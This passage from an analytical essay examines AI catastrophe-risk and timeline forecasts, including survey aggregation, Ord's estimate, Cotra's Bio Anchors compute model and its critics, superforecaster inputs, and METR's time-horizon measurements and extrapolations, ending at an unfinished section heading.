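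| How the answers are combined | Two experts | Bates's respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own product, ordinary mean | 36.5% | 17.3% |
| Each person's own product, geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Mixed chains, ordinary mean | 12.5% | 9.65% |
| Mixed chains, median | 4.5% | about 3% |
| Mixed chains, geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Mixing different people's answers assumes that someone who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next. That is doubtful for the two experts, who seem to disagree about AI in general rather than about three separate questions. Bates found only modest correlations between the real respondents' answers, but considers correlation the method's most serious weakness.

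Readers of the essay also objected to the geometric mean. Bates describes each product as the risk in a world we might be living in. If so, the overall probability has to be the ordinary mean of the products. The simulation gave a 7.6 percent chance of a world where the risk is above 35 percent. Those worlds alone add at least about 2.7 percentage points (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall risk, so it cannot be 1.6 percent on Bates's own figures.

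The geometric mean is easier to defend when the numbers are different people's forecasts of the same event. One of its advocates cites two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the mean or the median, but recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates replied that either average is defensible, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the main point was the spread. The spread supports the advice that funders should find out whether the risk is low or high before planning for something in between, but it doesn't support 1.6 percent as the probability of catastrophe. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, as a reader suggested, raised the figure to about 7 percent.

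Bates's survey also contains the clearest sign that people don't multiply consistently. Asked directly for the chance of catastrophe, respondents gave an average of 23.2 percent. Multiplying each person's own step estimates and averaging the products the same way, as a geometric mean of odds, gives 2.3 percent, a tenth of the direct figure. Bates considered the respondents consistent because 23.2 percent is close to 18.7 percent, which is also a geometric mean of odds. Some respondents skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap. The answer scale probably explains another part, since people who answer in whole percentages seldom go below 1 percent, while six estimates of 10 percent multiply to one in a million.

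### Ord's 1 in 10

Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper on alien civilisations by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, reached another widely quoted AI risk figure without such a method. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with harmful goals causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. That is more than half of his total for all dangers, which is 1 in 6 according to *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay that disputes his claim that this century is unusually dangerous.

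Ord says he started from what he describes as the expert view, that AI has about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. His total of 1 in 10 then implies a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He argued at length that the danger is real, but he didn't split that 1 in 5 into steps with their own probabilities. The figure is a judgment, and he wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which makes the range for AI about 3 to 30 percent. He also thought that a reader who preferred 1 in 100 should still treat AI as a global priority.

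Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10 percent is similar to Ord's, but it ends in 2070, about fifty years earlier, and covers only AI systems that seek power. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate should therefore give a higher one for the risk Ord estimated.

Ord has since described some changes that lower the risk and others that raise it. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he called it a big deal that leading systems were now language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book no longer applied directly. These models have also learned a great deal about human values from human writing, which leaves the problem of making them care about those values. But he thought the AI race had become more dangerous because the largest companies in the world had joined it. In a chain like Carlsmith's, a reader could account for the shift to language models at premise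 2, which depends on how useful planning systems are, and for the race at premise 4, but Ord's single figure has no separate premises to adjust.

In a July 2026 podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in ability, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Both views are compatible with a 1 in 2 chance of AGI within a hundred years. If he now thought its arrival this century nearly certain and kept his 1 in 5 estimate, his total risk estimate would double to about 20 percent.

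## Timelines computed from training compute

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system, and when somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra is one of the colleagues whose research Carlsmith used for his first premise. She defines TAI as AI that matches the impact of the Industrial Revolution by making the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now.

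The model, often called Bio Anchors, has five steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Make several estimates, each starting from a different biological comparison, or anchor, and give each one a range.
2. Weight each anchor by the probability that it is the right guide, and merge the ranges into one probability distribution.
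3. For each later year, lower the requirement to allow for better algorithms.
4. For the same year, multiply the largest sum anyone would spend on one training run by the number of operations a dollar buys.
5. Read off the share of the distribution that lies below this affordable amount. The median date is the year in which the share reaches 50 percent.

Strictly speaking, the result is the date when enough computation becomes affordable. Transformative AI could arrive later because of new regulation or a shortage of data, or earlier if someone finds a cheaper way to build it.

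### The anchors and their weights

Three of Cotra's six anchors start from the speed of the human brain, which she put at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She guessed that a network built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many to match it. From the proportions of existing networks, she inferred that such a system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Experiments with language models suggested how many training examples a network of that size needs. The training computation is then:

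operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra calls the seconds per example the horizon, meaning the time a system must act before its trainers can tell whether one version does better than another. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning a new profession could take years. Cotra found everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Because the computation is proportional to the horizon, the choice of horizon can change the answer by a factor of more than ten million. She split the range into three anchors.

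| Anchor | Comparison | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
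| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with a horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Cotra calculated the evolution figure by assuming that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, or 10⁴¹ over 10¹⁶ seconds. For the lifetime anchor, she used a multiplier because AI systems need far more data than a child does, and she chose its value of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily". She also cut the lowest part of each range, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built such a system.

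Cotra set the weights by judgment, starting with the anchors that require the most computation. She thought there was a 90 percent chance that the computation of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80 percent chance for the long-horizon amount or less. She then gave 35 percent to the three lowest anchors together and 30 percent to the medium horizon, which left 15 percent for the long horizon and 10 percent for evolution.

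Counting from the top of the table, the weights add up to 35 percent before the medium-horizon anchor and 65 percent once it is included, so the median requirement is close to 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra could see how someone might say one third where she said 80 percent, which would probably put the median above 10³⁸, more than 3,000 times higher. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, gives the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round in its guide to the model, but the median falls within the medium-horizon anchor either way.

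### From a requirement to a year

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, doubling about every two years. Spending would eventually level off at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for training every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

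A reader can follow the calculation by using one middle value for each input:

- Requirement: 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 algorithms. Halving every 3 years brings it down to about 10³⁴ by 2025.
- Budget: $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025.
- Gap: 10³⁴ ÷ (4 × 10²⁶) = 25 million-fold, or about 7.4 orders of magnitude.
- Growth: 1.32 (cheaper hardware) × 1.41 (more spending) × 1.26 (better algorithms) = 2.35-fold a year, or 0.37 orders of magnitude.
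- Wait: 7.4 ÷ 0.37 = 20 years, which leads to 2045.

The full model gives 2052, mainly because it slows each trend as it nears a ceiling. Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. According to Epoch AI, the model gives an 8 percent chance by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra also ran it with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the chance by 2036 as 2 percent with the conservative inputs, 18 percent with her best guesses and 45 percent with the aggressive ones.

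This table sorts the main inputs by origin.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the human genome | 750 megabytes | Measured |
| Speed of the human brain | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Chosen, with synapse counts and firing rates as a guide |
| Handicap of 2020 networks compared with the brain | 10-fold | Chosen |
| Parameters for a given speed | 1 for every 30 operations a second | Extrapolated from existing networks |
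| Examples needed in training | 6.3 times as many for 10 times the parameters | Extrapolated from language models |
| Horizon | 1 second to 32 years | Chosen |
| Weights of the anchors | 5 to 30 percent | Chosen |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Extrapolated, then adjusted |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, $100 billion in 2040 | Chosen, with company finances as a guide |
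| Requirement after better algorithms | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Measured on image classifiers, then adjusted |

Cotra released the draft in a post titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she wrote that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to spread the report's main charts on social media. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent most of her time on the distribution of compute requirements, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, which determine how fast the gap closes.

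### The mistake about algorithms

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, and counted the operations this took. The newest classifier needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the number needed had halved about every 16 months.

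She then slowed this rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image classification but cannot yet measure how efficiently a transformative system trains. She also thought progress on such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

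In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and a later extension of it with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The models assumed that effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. The models had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year. The models' growth rate for effective compute is higher than the 2.35-fold in the worked example, probably because the example covers only the years after 2025, when Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly.

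Alexander describes the whole distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between the 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor. The time needed to close a gap is its size in orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

| Assumed growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 |
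|---|---|---|---|
| As the models projected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Only the growth in computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes nearly nine of the ten years. This supports Alexander's view that the forecast would have been close if Cotra had got that figure right.

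The classifier data imply that algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year, and Cotra cut this to about 1.3-fold. On the logarithmic scale that matters here, her cut accounts for about 30 percent of the shortfall from 3.0, and the classifier data account for the rest. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so it was a poor guide to the most advanced systems.

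### Davidson's extension and the 2030 rerun

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. He estimated the training compute required to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks as well as the larger amount required to automate all of them, and filled in the levels between. In the model, AI that reaches the lower levels does some of the research itself, which speeds up progress toward full automation. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

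Davidson's addition can't explain why Cotra's date now looks late, because AI had hardly begun to speed up its own development in the years when her growth rate was wrong. Even 2043 seemed late to Alexander in 2026. When Crox ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and recent projections of companies' plans, the median became 2030.

Alexander notes that 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, but this adds limited support because many of them watch the same data. The rerun also keeps the original compute requirement, and an error there could have the same effect on the date as an error in the growth rate. At the original 3.6-fold annual growth, twelve years cover about 6.5 orders of magnitude. If transformative AI needs only about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, which is between Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, the original model would also have given 2032. Kokotajlo has said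 that he gets a median of about 2030 by changing only Cotra's distribution of compute requirements.

### How well anyone knows the growth rate

The figure of 10.7 is an estimate, because AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use. Outsiders infer it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of a training run. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-4.5 more than 10²⁶. Cotra's inputs implied 4 × 10²⁶ for the largest training run of 2025.

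Overestimating the computation used to train a model leads to underestimating algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later trains another that performs as well as the old methods would with 10.7 × 10²⁵. If outsiders think the new model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, they credit algorithms with a 3.0-fold gain. If it really took 1.8 × 10²⁵, algorithms gave a 5.9-fold gain. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold in both cases, so an estimate of total progress can be right even when its split between computation and algorithms is wrong.

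*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Crox's comparison and close to the second case. If that figure is right and computation also grew 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grew about 22-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude take nine years instead of twelve. If computation grew more slowly than outsiders thought, the time stays closer to twelve years. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth without the companies' own figures.

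The split matters most once companies can no longer increase their spending. With computation held constant, a remaining gap of three orders of magnitude would take about six years to close if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about four years if they improve sixfold.

### Other forecasters' inputs in the same models

In the 2022 tournament, participants forecast hardware prices, the cost of the largest training run and progress in image classification. The Forecasting Research Institute could therefore put their answers into Cotra's model in place of hers. The table shows the results for superforecasters, as reported in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

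| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

Hadshar uses a doubling time of 2.5 years for Cotra's spending, rather than the two years in the worked example, because the doubling slows after 2040. The 40-year difference comes mostly from spending, the largest single cause, and hardware prices. At the superforecasters' rate, the most expensive training run in the world would cost about $300 million in 2050, less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. The institute kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements in both cases, so the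 40-year difference reflects only disagreement about the trends.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million, which already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. They had made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date. Several teams also relied on outdated hardware prices, and their skill at forecasting other subjects did not make up for the poor data. They were bolder than Cotra only on algorithmic progress, but the rate they forecast was still far slower than the threefold yearly gain in Epoch AI's data. Their rate came from a question about image classifiers and was not adjusted for harder tasks.

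Epoch AI published its own compute model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its training computation grows. From these Epoch AI estimated how much training would make a model's writing indistinguishable from a person's over long stretches of text. Hadshar ran it with three sets of inputs:

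| Inputs on spending and algorithms | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 2036 | 70% |
| Tournament experts | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% |

Growth in spending is again the largest cause of the difference. In Epoch AI's defaults, spending rises by 34 to 91 percent a year, compared with 6 to 11 percent in the superforecasters' answers.

Epoch AI's model gives AGI by 2036 as its default result. Epoch AI described the model's outputs as what a well-informed extrapolation predicts and wrote that they "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views." Its staff had therefore not adjusted the date for anything the model leaves out, such as a shortage of data or a change in the trend.

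The superforecasters did not accept the dates calculated from their own answers either. In the institute's later survey, which counted a 15 percent jump in world output as transformative AI, they gave it less than a 4 percent chance by 2070. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about 35 percent and the Direct Approach 53 percent. Some of this gap may come from the different definitions, but much of it probably reflects doubt that affordable computation is enough to transform the economy. These models assume that it is, so changing their spending or hardware inputs cannot account for that doubt.

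### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he did not trust the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture, just as better engines alone would not have produced an aeroplane before engineers knew how to fly one. He also argued that the predicted date was too late, because either existing methods would work sooner or researchers would have time to find better ones.

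*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, answers that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra explicitly did not make about how transformative AI will be developed. His separate essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route, so the year it becomes affordable can serve as a rough latest date. On that reading, an early arrival would not refute the method. But Cotra also gave 2050 as her overall median, and readers used it as a forecast. The latest date also depends on the assumed growth rate, which was wrong by a factor of three a year.

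Alexander credits Yudkowsky's conclusion but not his reasoning. He writes that by 2026 no new approach had overturned the relationship between computation and ability, and existing methods had improved faster than Cotra expected.

A reply to the retrospective disputes this. Since 2024, companies have improved their systems partly by giving them more computation when they answer, as well as in training. The reply treats this as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, and points out that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander had mentioned the change but thought it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. One reader of the reply agreed with him, arguing that the gain is limited because computation spent on answers soon costs more than hiring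 people. It is unclear how much of Epoch AI's 10.7 would remain without this change, so the evidence doesn't settle the point.

The reply is more persuasive about the anchors. Alexander had defended them by noting that the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. But that doesn't make the average reliable, because the remaining anchor still depends on guesses about the brain, the handicap of 2020 networks and the horizon. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of Cotra's draft, the economist David Roodman had raised a related objection. He mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to every hypothesis.

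The reply also explains when rough guesses can be multiplied safely. If an estimate has five factors and each guess is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. If each guess may be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the typical error is almost seven orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, an error that large moves the date by twelve years. Several of Cotra's inputs, especially the horizon, are closer to the second case.

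The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long fall in the price of computation) would continue. In the worked example, if hardware stopped getting cheaper in 2025, the wait would rise from 20 years to about 30, even if spending could grow without limit. If algorithms instead improved threefold a year from 2025, the wait would fall to about 10 years. The date was therefore about as sensitive to algorithms as to Moore's law. Nostalgebraist mentioned the weak basis of the algorithm forecast only in passing, but was right that a long and complicated calculation rested on one or two loosely estimated inputs.

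Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified why this wasn't apparent from the model. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide range but used single numbers for the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency. Even if the requirement were known exactly, growth rates between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold would put the date between 12 and 22 years away. Cotra's published distribution leaves out that uncertainty, so its 8 percent chance by 2030 is too firm.

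So far, events have tested only the growth rate. Alexander judged the 2050s date implausible by comparing it with other people's current forecasts of AGI, which could be wrong too. The event Cotra forecast was also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because it required the world economy to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. One reader of the debate still expects such growth around 2045 and sees no reason to call her date refuted. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, two years after the report.

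## Timelines extrapolated from METR's time horizons

METR tests finished AI systems, and forecasters extend the trend in its results to a date, whereas compute models forecast AI ability from what companies spend on training. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI would complete half of all month-long software tasks by about 2030. The AI Futures Project has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

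Extrapolating a date from METR's tests takes judgment at every stage. Choices about how to measure a time horizon mostly move the date by months, but the choice of trend and endpoint can move it by years.

### From tasks to a time horizon

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its test suite (METR, 2026). The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program can check every answer, and no task takes a person more than about 30 hours.

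METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary mean is 5. In METR's list of the method's limitations, one of the 2025 paper's main authors estimates that using the ordinary mean would lengthen METR's tasks by a similar proportion, about 25 percent.

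METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The longest tasks depend most on such estimates. In a spring 2026 review of its method's weak points, METR compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80 percent of estimates fell within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might really take 4 hours or 64. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, because that group includes many tasks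 whose length was overestimated. The horizons of the strongest models are therefore probably too long.

Each AI attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100 percent towards zero as tasks get longer, to each AI's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, and h and β are the two numbers that METR fits. When t equals h the chance is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off with length. Setting p to 80 percent and solving for t gives the other figure METR publishes:

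80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released early in 2026, the 50 percent horizon h was 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results. The 80 percent horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. With a β of 1, it would be 3 hours. A model's 50 percent horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a task it can do reliably.

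An AI's success rate also varies widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the full data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same outcome for 83 percent of pairs of an AI and a task, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

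### How far the choices move one model's result

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve each time. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, METR had reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

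The table applies different choices to Opus 4.6, most of them from METR's own checks. The last column shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 167 hours (one working month) if horizons doubled every 4.3 months.

| Choice | 50% horizon | Wait for a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 12 hours | 16 months |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 18 months |
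| Use another reasonable curve (low end) | About 8 hours | 19 months |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours | 19 months |
| Leave out public tasks | 7.2 hours | 20 months |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 hours | 21 months |
| Bottom of the confidence interval | 5.3 hours | 21 months |
| Top of the confidence interval | 66 hours | 6 months |

The second row gives the AI a better record but a shorter horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a flatter slope. A flatter slope pushes the 50 percent point towards longer tasks, where METR has few results to constrain it. In March 2026, METR found that a regularization mistake in its software had been penalising steep slopes, which had the same effect. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons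 by up to 20 percent, and a 20 percent reduction makes the extrapolated date a little over a month later.

METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent. Five of the published tasks, from a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench, cause nearly all of the drop. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can greatly affect one model's result.

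In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A working month is ten times that long, and more than five times as long as the suite's longest task. Anyone who used version 1.1 to forecast month-long tasks extended the trend beyond the point where METR could have checked the forecast.

### The small-sample objection

Critics doubt that the chart can support a forecast because it relies on so few long tasks. METR concedes much of this criticism for individual models. In the list of limitations, the author says they have no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, which was fine at first but became a problem as models caught up with the longest tasks.

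The defence is that the growth rate can be estimated without precise horizons, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length and moderate errors in individual horizons hardly change the slope. The author's example is GPT-2, whose horizon could be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds without much effect on the trend. In a rough check that supports this, a line drawn from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Opus 4.6 seven years later gives a doubling time of 5.1 months if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and 6.1 months if it was 3 seconds. The doubling time would change less with a line fitted through all the models. ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

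This defence is weaker for the recent, faster trend, which covers fewer doublings. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later, had a horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 2 months. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7.2 hours, and the implied doubling time is nearly 5 months.

A consistent error in the long tasks could affect the trend too. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and make the doubling time wrong. This can't be tested with the published data.

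### From a trend to a date

The last step needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That is 16 months at 4.3 months per doubling, the rate METR found for recent models in version 1.1, or 27 months at the original rate of 7 months per doubling.

The estimated doubling time depends mostly on which models a forecaster includes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated 210 days for the whole period, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. The table shows how long growth from a 12-hour time horizon would take at four published doubling rates.

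| Doubling time | Basis | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,004 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 6.1 months | ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 23 months | 45 months |
| 4.3 months | METR's version 1.1, recent models | 16 months | 32 months |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 14 months | 27 months |

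Counted from February 2026, the dates in the table range from spring 2027 to mid-2030. METR chose one working month as the endpoint rather than measuring it. Using a working year instead would add 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at the faster of METR's two rates and 25 months at the slower one. Removing the public tasks from Opus 4.6's result adds only 3 to 5 months.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If a forecaster wants AI to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, the starting point for Opus 4.6 is 1.2 hours instead of 12. The wait is then 31 months at the faster rate and 50 at the slower one, almost the same as for year-long tasks at 50 percent. A forecast for month-long tasks can therefore be ambiguous by a year or two if it doesn't specify the success rate.

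It is also unclear what reaching a very long time horizon would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. A METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the job with no help. The suite has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, so the question has no right answer.

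### Curves that fit equally well

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. Critics object that other curves fit METR's points about as well and give different dates. In the 2025 paper, though, an exponential fit models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change where the ceiling falls.

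That is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule one out. They can't rule out faster growth either. METR's author accepts the argument that AGI would have an unlimited horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on when that will happen. The comparison with a hyperbola ended before most of the recent speed-up.

Four invented paths show how much this matters. Each starts at 12 hours with a doubling time of 4.3 months.

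| What happens to the doubling time | Horizon after 13 months | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 128 hours | 14 months | 23 months |
| It stays constant | 98 hours | 16 months | 32 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 82 hours | 19 months | 44 months |
| It returns to 7 months after one year | 92 hours | 19 months | 44 months |

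After 13 months, the highest and lowest paths differ by a factor of 1.6. METR's confidence intervals usually extend about a factor of 2 in each direction, so one new model's result would not be enough to distinguish the paths. The paths give similar dates for month-long tasks, but their dates for year-long tasks differ by 21 months. The critics' objection is therefore right for distant thresholds but matters much less for near ones.

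The last path is plausible. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the release of version 1.1, puts recent growth at 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Part of the recent gain came from devoting a growing share of computation to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that share can't keep growing.

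A deeper objection is that whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. On METR's chart, going from 3 to 30 minutes counts the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AIs and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so the first step is much easier.

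Their version predicted results on tasks it had not seen better than METR's did. It changed the horizons most for older models in the 2-to-15-minute range. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern. Horizons could jump to a month quickly without a large gain in ability if month-long tasks are only slightly harder than week-long ones, or stall while AI keeps improving if they are much harder.

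### What a time horizon does not mean

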